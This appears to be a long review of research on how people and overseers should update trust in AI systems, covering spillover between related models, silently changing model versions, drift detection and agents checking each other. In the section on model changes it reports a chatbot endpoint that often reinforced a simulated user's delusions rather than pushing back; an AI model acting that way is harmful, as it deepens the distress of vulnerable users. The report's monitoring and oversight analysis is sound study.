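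### When one failure is evidence about another system

In the gauge experiments, the aids failed independently, so the bad aid's mistakes gave no information about the others' reliability. But AI systems may fail for a shared reason. For example, two products can run on the same underlying model, and a flaw in it would affect both.

Suppose 10% of base models have a flaw that makes them fail on half of all contracts, while the rest fail on 10%. A system with no record then has a 14% chance of failing on its next contract. System C has failed on two of its three contracts, which raises the probability that its base model has the flaw from 10% to 61%, and its chance of failing on the next contract to 34%. The table shows how this should change the overseer's trust in other systems.

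| System | Contracts right | Chance of failure if unrelated to C | Chance of failure if it has the same base model as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | none yet | 14% | 34% |
| A | 5 of 5 | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| B | 18 of 20 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A newcomer that uses the same model as C should be trusted as little as C. If there is only an even chance that they share a model, the newcomer's estimate is 24%, halfway between C's estimate and that of a newcomer with no link to C. A's estimate worsens by only three points, because its five correct contracts already make the flaw unlikely. C's failures barely change B's estimate, even if the two certainly use the same model, because B has a longer record.

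The cause of the failure matters as much as whether the systems are related. A flaw in a base model can affect every product built on it, but a fault in one product's software for reading scanned pages affects only that product. Systems from different developers can make the same error if, for example, all their training data predates a new statute. A vendor that tests carelessly may have problems across all its products. If an ambiguous request from the overseer misled C, it could also mislead A and B, whoever made them.

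An experiment could separate justified from unjustified spillover by varying both how closely two systems are related and how much people have seen of the second one. Justified spillover should be larger for related systems and should shrink as the second system's record grows. Existing experiments offer only hints about whether spillover follows this pattern. Longoni and colleagues' participants responded to a description of how similar the algorithms were, but in Okuoka and colleagues' experiment, general trust rose about as much for the drone as for another car, which suggests that people paid little attention to whether the devices did similar work.

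An overseer can run a smaller test by giving A and B the two contracts that C failed, along with a few that C got right. If A fails the same two and passes the rest, it may have C's weakness, or those two contracts may just be hard. If B runs on a different model and passes those two, it becomes more likely that A and C share a weakness.

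## Do people learn where each system is strong and where it is weak?

Spillover can also occur within a single system. A lawyer whose AI assistant has just botched a translation may expect less of it on the next contract, while one whose assistant writes good code may stop checking its contract reviews. To avoid both mistakes, people need to form a separate expectation for each domain and revise it as results come in.

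### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when it judged whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when it planned a day's travel, and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the tasks came in random order. Participants either answered each question themselves or delegated it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

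The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The required change depends on how firmly a person held the initial belief, so they worked out a prior strength for each participant in each task. Before the first question, participants estimated the AI's chance of being right and said what their estimate would be after seeing one right answer and after seeing one wrong answer.

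Suppose a participant says 70%, 73% and 63%. Under a Beta distribution with a prior strength of n, the last two numbers differ by 1/(n + 1). Here they differ by 0.10, so n is 9, and the participant is treating the initial belief as worth nine past results. After result number t, Bayes' rule moves the belief by

(result − current belief) / (n + t),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the AI gets the first question wrong, the step is −0.70/10, which takes the belief from 70% to 63%, as the participant said it would.

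On average, participants moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule implies. The participant in the example would drop to about 66% instead of 63%. After ten grammar questions with three right answers, Bayes' rule would put the belief at 49%. Someone who always moved only 0.52 times as far would still be at 59%, so conservatism adds ten points to the error. Even 49% is far above the AI's true 30%, because the starting belief counts as much as nine imagined results, almost as many as the ten real ones.

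The benchmark tests whether people follow their own stated rule, which may be a poor one. A participant who said that no result would change their mind much, and then barely changed it, would match the benchmark while learning almost nothing. The 0.52 figure may also exaggerate the conservatism. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions would add noise to the calculated steps, making the relationship look weaker than it is. Only 3,430 changes in belief passed the strictest quality checks. Looser checks gave 0.47 to 0.49, but they let in more careless answers, so they don't show whether 0.52 is too low.

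### How much should carry over to the next task?

Participants' beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. When one person's belief was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they think a rational user would carry nothing over between unrelated tasks.

That standard is too strict, because partial pooling justifies some carryover when domains are related. Someone might be equally unsure how well an assistant will do on two tasks, and think that if it beats expectations by 10 points on one, it will typically beat them by 3 on the other. They expect a correlation of 0.3, so they should carry over 30% of any change in belief about one task to the other. Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to be correlated, though less so among models of similar strength, so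 a sensible person could choose a carryover of 0.3 to 0.4.

It is less clear how much of the carryover comes from the AI's performance. Optimistic people may give high numbers at the end of one task and the start of the next, whatever the AI does. Other analyses in the paper's appendix help separate these explanations.

| What differs by 10 points | Difference in the next starting belief |
|---|---|
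| Belief at the end of the previous task (main analysis) | 3.0 points |
| The same, in a simpler regression | 4.3 points |
| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task | 0.9 points |

Comparing people only with themselves removes the influence of general optimism and leaves almost no effect. But this estimate is probably too low. It uses two starting beliefs per person, and an unusually high starting belief in the second task also raises the belief at the end of that task, which distorts the comparison with the third task.

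The AI's actual accuracy is a better guide, because the task order was random and optimism can't change how often the AI is right. Participants who had just seen the AI score 90% rather than 30% started the next task with beliefs about 5 points higher. Those two records would leave beliefs about 16 points apart for someone with a prior strength of 9 who takes half-sized steps, so roughly a third of the difference carried over. With prior strengths between 2 and 20, the share would range from a fifth to a half. Some carryover therefore seems real, and its size is defensible.

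The starting beliefs are more worrying because they depended so little on the task. After adjustment for carryover, participants expected the AI to do slightly worse on pictures than on grammar, though not significantly so, when it was actually three times as accurate on pictures. Their starting beliefs depended more on their general attitude to automation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher, a larger effect than that of a 60-point difference in accuracy on the previous task.

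Participants could not have known the three accuracy levels in advance, and the grammar result would have surprised most people, because an AI that is right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question does worse than chance. People may form better expectations about a real assistant they have used for months.

A stronger test of rationality would measure carryover to the third task separately. Someone who has seen the same AI score 90% on one task and 30% on another has learned that its performance is uneven, and should carry less over to the next task. The published analysis estimates a single rate of carryover for both changes of task, so it can't show whether participants carried less over the second time.

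Their choices did differ between tasks. When people said they believed in the AI equally, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for travel planning as for grammar, and more than three times as high for pictures as for grammar. This may be partly because planning a trip takes more work than judging a sentence. People who were confident in their own ability delegated less, even when they thought as highly of the AI as others did.

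### Expecting one general ability

An earlier experiment gave people more evidence about each domain and compared their expectations of AI and of other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another player, either an AI system or a person. Two-thirds of them then saw both actual scores.

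Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. They used the scores participants expected from the other player, so the analysis measured perceived ability. They then compared a version in which each player had one general ability with a version in which each had four, one per topic.

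People notice that an AI is better at some topics than others. The version with four abilities predicted participants' later estimates better, giving about 10% more probability to each estimate about an AI and about 7% more to each estimate about a human.

They also expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. When a weak AI did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts. Their first estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low, so lowering them made them less accurate. In the last round, the estimates were still close to the AI's overall average.

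Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, but the initial expectation wasn't necessarily wrong. To make the AI and human players comparable, the researchers matched their scores topic by topic, using different language models for different topics where necessary. The "AI system" shown to participants was therefore as uneven as a person. A single real model might have been more even.

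The failure to adjust afterwards is harder to defend. By the final round, participants with feedback had seen the AI's results on 36 questions per topic. At that point, an overseer using partial pooling with a prior strength of 10 would give a topic's own results 78% of the weight. But participants had to remember the scores, and a written table might have helped.

Without feedback, experience can make people's judgement worse. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people know when AI saves them time on simple tasks such as arithmetic or naming an Olympic medallist. On the easier tasks, using a chatbot took ten seconds longer than working alone. Yet people who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it. They were also more likely to think AI was faster, but had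 no chance to see how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The study measured speed rather than correctness, but an overseer who never checks a system's contracts similarly lacks the feedback needed to judge it.

### What people infer from a single answer

In both experiments described so far, the researchers chose the domains. In practice, people decide for themselves which tasks resemble each other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these decisions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

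The researchers call the pattern behind these revisions the human generalization function. It maps a question and the model's answer to a person's belief that the model will get another question right. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing the answer to one question didn't change people's beliefs about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, shouldn't affect expectations about arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of pairs like this, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and showed those pairs more often. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, the model ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

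People changed their minds more often after wrong answers than after right ones. On random pairs, the estimated chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This may be because wrong answers were more surprising, rather than because people were biased against AI. Someone who expects an AI model to be right 80% of the time should adjust that expectation four times as much after a failure as after a success.

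Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and so give it single-variable problems that it gets wrong. A user of the first model may learn to give it only arithmetic.

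If there are ten questions of each kind, the first model gets ten questions and answers all of them correctly. The second gets 30 and answers 20 correctly, a success rate of 67%. But the second model also solves ten problems that the first user has to do by hand. Its user is worse off only if the harm from a wrong answer outweighs the work saved by a right one, as it usually would for contracts sent out unread.

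The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker than the argument. The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their answers, using different penalties for misplaced confidence. GPT-4 did best of the eight for a user who relies on a model when it is more likely than not to be right, but worst for a user who requires 99% confidence. However, the eight scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

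At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model, on average, on the questions it got wrong. The researchers estimate that, on the questions each model got wrong, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering correctly and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%. The ranking is also out of date, since all eight models date from 2023 or earlier. A more useful result is that after seeing one answer, people had little idea which questions either model would fail.

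### Judging AI by what people find hard

Some of the inferences people made in that study depended on how difficult the question was. They inferred little about whether the model could do chemistry from a correct answer to an easy question about colours, but they counted a wrong answer against the model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, think people are applying a rule that works for judging other people, and call this human projection.

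People assume that performance depends on a single ability, so they take success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability. Teachers interpret test results the same way. People also assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI, which can be badly wrong. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance, such as common sense, so human intuitions are very unreliable about how AI's abilities extend from one task to another.

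Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and its accuracy had no relation to how hard people found the questions. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They relied on human difficulty about half as much as a separate group did when predicting other people's answers.

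Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one more question. A success raised their expectations about 13 points more if the question was 80 points harder, and a failure lowered them about 5 points more if the question was 68 points easier.

These errors can lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing. If an AI beats people on one kind of task, someone who projects fully will conclude that it has more ability than they do and so must beat them on other kinds too. In theory, such a person never settles on using the AI for only some of the work.

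To test whether this happens, the researchers gave participants 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, and let them choose whether the AI or a random person would attempt each one. Participants saw whether their choice succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants chose who would attempt ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people.

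One group saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. In this group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best split. In the other group, which saw the same AI presented as a "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best split. Most people in both groups learned where the AI was stronger, and fewer overused it when it seemed less human.

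The evidence that participants made the best choice more often comes from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less overuse with the black box, but no increase in how often participants made the best choice. Many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people found harder, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. An overseer can similarly tell a team which kinds of work each system does well.

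Dreyfuss and Raux also studied parents who saw answers from Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks from answers that people have checked in advance, so its typical mistake is to give good advice on the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

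The 905 participants each read five real conversations with a chatbot. The first three contained useful answers and the last two contained mistakes. Half the participants saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and half saw stranger ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless. The strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw strange mistakes (about six people) and 3.3% of the others (about 15) used the chatbot.

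The researchers consider this an overreaction, because Dewey's answers were mostly very useful and a strange mistake is weaker evidence of its overall quality than it would be of a person's. But participants had seen only five answers, and they might reasonably have taken a reply about baby food as a sign that something in the software was broken. Strange mistakes are also easier to notice than plausible ones. A parent who asked about car seats will immediately notice advice about food. An overseer who drops a system because its mistakes look absurd may end up with one whose mistakes are harder to catch.

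### Do errors on easy tasks do more damage?

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, a tool that fails on easy tasks should lose more trust than one that fails equally often on hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

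Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. For each diagram, the computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who ignores risk and effort, and thinks the tool will succeed half the time, should bid 25 cents.

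Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but the effect was small. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the bids reflect beliefs, participants expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, after seeing rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. A 40-point difference in performance therefore produced only a 12-point difference in implied belief. This would be the right response for someone whose prior carried as much weight as about 23 results, but it could also be conservatism, the tendency to update too little on new evidence. The level of the bids is harder to interpret, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill.

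Average bids did not differ significantly by whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, and the adjusted difference was about one cent. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of five cents, so it could easily have missed an effect of two or three cents, which is about how much two additional errors lowered the bid.

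There were two exceptions. When participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, errors on simple diagrams lowered their ratings more than errors on complex ones did. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a new test.

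The main result seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's, but their theory doesn't clearly predict a difference here. In their experiment, participants saw a single success or failure. In the diagram experiment, a tool that failed on the five simplest diagrams also succeeded on the five most complex. Failures on simple diagrams lower the estimate of the tool's ability, while successes on complex ones raise it. In the basic form of item response theory, these effects cancel exactly because only the total number of right answers affects the estimate. Someone who expected the tool to fail more often on diagrams that people find harder could therefore bid the same on average in both conditions.

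Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that people can rely on a tool with an unusual pattern of errors as long as the pattern is clear, as they do with a calculator, which does arithmetic very well and nothing else. In the researchers' experiment, a tendency to fail on simple diagrams was about as easy to notice as a tendency to fail on complex ones.

Participants who noticed the pattern should have bid less for the kind of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail. The planned tests compared only average bids across all diagrams, so they don't show whether participants learned this. The researchers propose a follow-up in which the errors depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose failures they can't predict than on one that fails at easy tasks.

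## How much weight should the latest result get?

The assistants in these learning experiments were as good at the last question as at the first. But systems in real use change, because developers release new versions and teams rewrite prompts or start sending harder work. So an overseer who has just seen a system fail has to decide whether to give that result more weight than older ones.

If a system's reliability is fixed, the latest result should get the same weight as any other. The Beta-binomial estimate uses only the numbers of successes and failures, so B's 18 successes out of 20 on contracts give an estimate of 86% whether the two mistakes came first or last. But if reliability can change, the oldest results may not reflect how reliable the system is now.

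### Letting old results fade

One remedy is to shrink the old counts a little every time a new result comes in. The overseer picks a factor q between 0 and 1 and calculates

new successes = q × old successes + x

new failures = q × old failures + (1 − x),

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prior is then added as usual, without fading.

With q = 0.9, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. In a long record these weights add up to 1/(1 − q), or 10, so the whole record carries about as much weight as ten results at full weight. This total is called the effective memory. The last ten results carry 65% of the weight, and older results carry the rest. The table applies these weights to the contract records, with a uniform prior.

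| Record on contracts | Estimate without fading | Estimate with q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A, 5 of 5 | 86% | 84% |
| B, 18 of 20, mistakes in the first two | 86% | 88% |
| B, 18 of 20, mistakes in the last two | 86% | 73% |

With fading, B leads if its mistakes are old and trails by 11 points if they are new.

Fading keeps the estimate noisy, however many checks the overseer runs. If a system is always 90% reliable, 200 checks without fading give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but with q = 0.9 the standard error stays at about 7 points. The faded estimate does adjust faster when reliability changes. If the system drops from 90% to 60% after 100 checks, then ten checks later the plain average will still be around 87%, while the faded one will be around 70%.

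A memory of ten results covers a month for someone who checks ten contracts a month, and three days for someone who checks a hundred. The timing of developers' updates doesn't depend on how many checks the overseer runs, so it may make more sense to shrink the counts once a month than after each check. Monthly shrinking also discounts the record of a system that has had no work lately, which shrinking per check would leave unchanged. If only the mix of tasks has changed, the overseer should reweight the old results to match the new mix instead of shrinking them, because old results on leases are still good evidence about leases.

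### Systems that change under the same name

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) examines how often deployed systems change. For more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software reaches a model. Every hour they sent each one the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave for the first piece of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's values with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual range.

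They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nearly all involved models with public weights, served by various hosting companies, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. The method also can't tell whether a model got better, got worse or moved to different hardware, so 0.86 is not the rate at which reliability changes.

Some model names are designed to switch to a new version when the provider releases one. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine AI providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that a customer can pin to one fixed version, and only two list which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. An overseer who spread 20 contract checks over a year under that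 name would have about three results per version. People who use a chatbot in a browser are worse off, because none of the seven providers with a comparable chatbot disclose which dated version is running.

A model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user who is sliding into delusion. It compared October 2025 results for the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" with another benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. The word "latest" in the endpoint's name suggests that the model behind it may be updated. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in set-up could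 explain the change, but that is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

Even a fixed model can behave differently when the product around it changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users complained, but at first Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. In later tests, the instruction to keep answers short lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

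Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 checks before the change and as many after it, by the formula used earlier for comparing two systems. An ordinary overseer has little chance of noticing a drop that small, so it makes more sense to plan for large ones.

### Announced and unannounced changes

When the overseer knows the date of a change, gradual fading works poorly because it discounts useful results from after the change and gives too much weight to those from before it. The old results still have some value, since a new version of a good contract reviewer is probably still a decent one. Instead of discarding them, the overseer can multiply the old counts once by a fraction that reflects how similar the two versions are likely to be.

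Suppose B gets an update and then fails two of its next five contracts. The estimate is 81% if the overseer keeps the whole old record, 71% with a quarter of it, and 57% with none of it. The right fraction to keep depends on how much earlier updates changed the results, which the overseer can learn only by keeping separate records for each version.

Rerunning old tasks is quicker than waiting for new ones. *RADE* (2026), which proposes a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running a fixed set of test requests on the old and new versions and measuring the share whose outcomes differ. The new outcomes may be better, so a share above zero isn't a failure, but the overseer can then look at the requests that changed.

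Some of those differences will be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 GPT models in which repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At 7%, an overseer who reruns 20 contracts on an unchanged system has a 77% chance of seeing at least one different outcome. Four or more different outcomes would occur only about 5% of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold for suspecting a real change.

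*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that customers treat a model update like any other software update, with automatic tests that block it until it meets their standards. This only works for customers who can stay on the old version in the meantime.

The overseer needs an alarm for unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues' method is cheap, at an estimated 14 cents a year per endpoint, but fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace return the probabilities it requires. They also mention an older method from industrial quality control, the CUSUM chart, which works on ordinary checks too. In a simple version, the overseer keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each mistake adds 3, each right answer subtracts 1, and the score never drops below zero. If it reaches 9, as it would after three mistakes in a row, the overseer investigates.

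For a system that stays at 90%, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 515 checks. It takes longer to detect smaller declines, averaging about 13 checks if reliability has fallen to 60% and about 61 if it has fallen to 80%. After an alarm, the overseer can rerun the fixed test set and, if the change looks real, cut the old counts as it would after an announced update.

### Why people might favour the latest result

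The best-known account of how people combine evidence that arrives in sequence is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In it, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it after each new item. If b is the belief that a system will get the next task right, a simple form of the model is

after a right answer: new belief = b + β(1 − b)

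after a wrong answer: new belief = b − αb,

where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good news. The higher the belief, the further bad news lowers it and the less good news can raise it. Hogarth and Einhorn called this a contrast effect.

The contrast effect produces recency. Someone who starts at 70%, with both sensitivities at 0.2, moves to 76% after a right answer and then to 61% after a wrong one. The same answers in the opposite order take them to 56% and then 65%. Whatever the starting point, the order that ends with the right answer finishes higher by αβ, here 4 percentage points. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), which applies the model to financial judgements, notes that order makes no difference if the answers are all right or all wrong.

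The model predicts recency for short, mixed series when people revise their opinion after every item, or when the items are complex. A single judgement at the end of a short, simple series can instead favour early evidence (primacy), because people may anchor on the first items and treat the rest as one adjustment. Long series also favour early items, because people become less sensitive to new ones. An early test, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found recency for mixed evidence, and more of it when the items were further apart in value. The effect persisted even after training.

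Whether it is a mistake to favour recent results depends on how often the system changes. When α and β are equal, the belief-adjustment formula is the same as the fading estimate for a long record, with both sensitivities equal to 1 − q. Someone who always moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result therefore behaves like an overseer who uses q = 0.9. A common model of trust in automation also has this form. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes Gao and Lee's version, in which today's trust is a weighted average of yesterday's trust and the person's current belief about what the automation can do, plus random noise. Someone who updates this way will do well with a system that changes often, but worse than they need to with one that doesn't. An experiment can therefore show that people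 are wrong to favour recent results only if it gives them good reason to think that the system is stable.

### One error, early or late

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how the timing of an AI system's mistake affects trust. Each of the 364 participants saw a system label 14 images, in the role of either a military operator looking for threats or a moderator protecting children on social media. The system made either no mistakes or one, which came on the first image, the last image or a random one. Every mistake was a false alarm, either severe or minor. Participants said whether they agreed with each label, saw the right answer, and rated their trust at the end on a five-point scale.

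Average trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. With about 91 people in each group, that gap is only about one standard error. The two sets of participants who saw no error differed by more, averaging 3.40 and 3.26, even though error severity could not have affected them.

Timing may matter more when the error is severe. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe late error and 3.35 after a minor late one (3.30 in the paper's appendix). Trust was 0.26 points lower when a severe error came last than when it came first, but slightly higher when a minor error came last. But when the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, this interaction between timing and severity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the effect of timing itself was barely significant (p = 0.047).

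The only significant differences between individual groups were in the military scenario, where trust was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower after a severe late error than after a minor error or none. None of these differences was between a severe late error and a severe early one, so they are better evidence about severity than about timing. With 16 groups of about 23 people, the experiment had little chance of separating the effects of severity and timing within one scenario.

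Participants also rated their trust immediately after the last image. Those who saw a late error had no chance to watch the system recover, and the rating can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### First impressions

An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan had people review 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a name supposedly given by an AI system. Nineteen of the names were right. Half the participants saw all the correctly named pictures first, and the other half saw them last. Some participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five pictures.

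Order had no significant effect on the novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't spot the mistakes. Experienced participants who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors came in. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, and it mostly stayed low. Only eight of these 27 people said afterwards that their trust had risen, although the system had made no errors on the last 19 pictures.

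The first-impression effect is real, but the headline comparison, average trust over the eight ratings, exaggerates it. Even someone who tracked the system's accuracy perfectly would report a higher average in the group that saw right names first, about 80% compared with 17% in the other group, although both would finish at 47.5%. The final estimates of accuracy are more informative because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Experienced participants who had seen the right names first still gave significantly higher final estimates.

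Several differences could explain why late errors had slightly more effect in one experiment and early errors had clearly more in the other. The belief-adjustment model predicts more weight on early evidence in a long series, such as forty pictures. Nourani and colleagues' participants also had to judge the names themselves, so someone who had already stopped trusting the system may have doubted its right answers too. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the truth after each image. Also, 21 errors in a row are much stronger evidence about a system than one error. Freel and colleagues review experiments with robots that conflict in the same way. In one, failures at the end of a task reduced trust the most, and in another, severe errors at the start did.

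An overseer therefore can't assume that a team will overreact to the latest failure. A specialist who saw a system fail in its first week may still distrust it after months of good work, especially if nobody tells them which outputs were right.

### Moving too little and still favouring the latest result

People can favour recent results even though, as Biswas and colleagues found, they move only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. They can adjust too little after each result (conservatism) and still let earlier results count for less than later ones in their final judgment (recency).

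Suppose a user starts with a belief of 50% and a prior strength of 4, and the system then gets three tasks right and one wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the user should move a fifth of the way towards the first result, a sixth towards the second, a seventh towards the third and an eighth towards the fourth. Instead, the user moves a tenth of the way towards each result.

| Order of results | Bayes' rule, after each result | The user, after each result |
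|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong | 60%, 67%, 71%, 62.5% | 55%, 59.5%, 63.6%, 57.2% |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 40%, 50%, 57%, 62.5% | 45%, 50.5%, 55.5%, 59.9% |

Each of the user's steps is too short, and the final belief is too close to 50% whether the mistake comes early or late. But a late mistake leaves that belief 2.7 points lower than an early one. The user's steps don't shrink as evidence accumulates, so the last result has 37% more influence than the first. After six results, the step Bayes' rule requires falls to a tenth, and the same user will overreact from then on.

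A user who always took exactly half the required step would instead give earlier results more weight. Their steps would shrink at the right rate, but each would be too small to reduce the influence of earlier results to the level of the new one, so the first of the four results would have 28% more influence than the last. We can't tell which kind of user someone is from an average step size, such as Biswas and colleagues' figure.

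### When AI agents check each other

AI systems that work in teams also have to decide how much to check each other. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to check another. An agent can also volunteer a password, but it dies if any part is wrong. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three agents ran on the same AI model, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

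Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked when it could remember earlier games than when it couldn't. With a teammate that was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Two smaller models cut back much less or hardly at all.

When the teammate failed in the first game and was right in the next ten, Opus still made 2.1 checks per game. Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. This was true of most of the models that had formed trust, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked as little as it did with a perfect teammate. Slow recovery may be sound reasoning rather than a bias. With a uniform prior, a teammate that starts with a failure needs 11 successes to reach the estimated reliability that one with no failures reaches after five.

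The effect of clustering is harder to justify. Chen compared two failures in a row, in games 1 and 2, with failures in games 1 and 5. If the teammate's reliability is fixed, the two records are equally strong evidence. If older results count for less, the second record should cause more suspicion, because one of its failures is more recent. The Claude models were instead more suspicious after failures in a row. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent's part of the password after consecutive failures, and 24% after separated ones. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents carry a compressed story from game to game, and that two failures in a row are more likely to become "this teammate is unreliable".

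Part of the gap may come from how Chen averaged the results. When the failures were spaced apart, the average includes three games played before the second failure. This could explain perhaps a third of the gap for Opus, but not the much larger gap for Sonnet. The total number of checks was nearly the same whether the failures were clustered or spaced apart, so clustering changed where the agents looked but not how much they checked.

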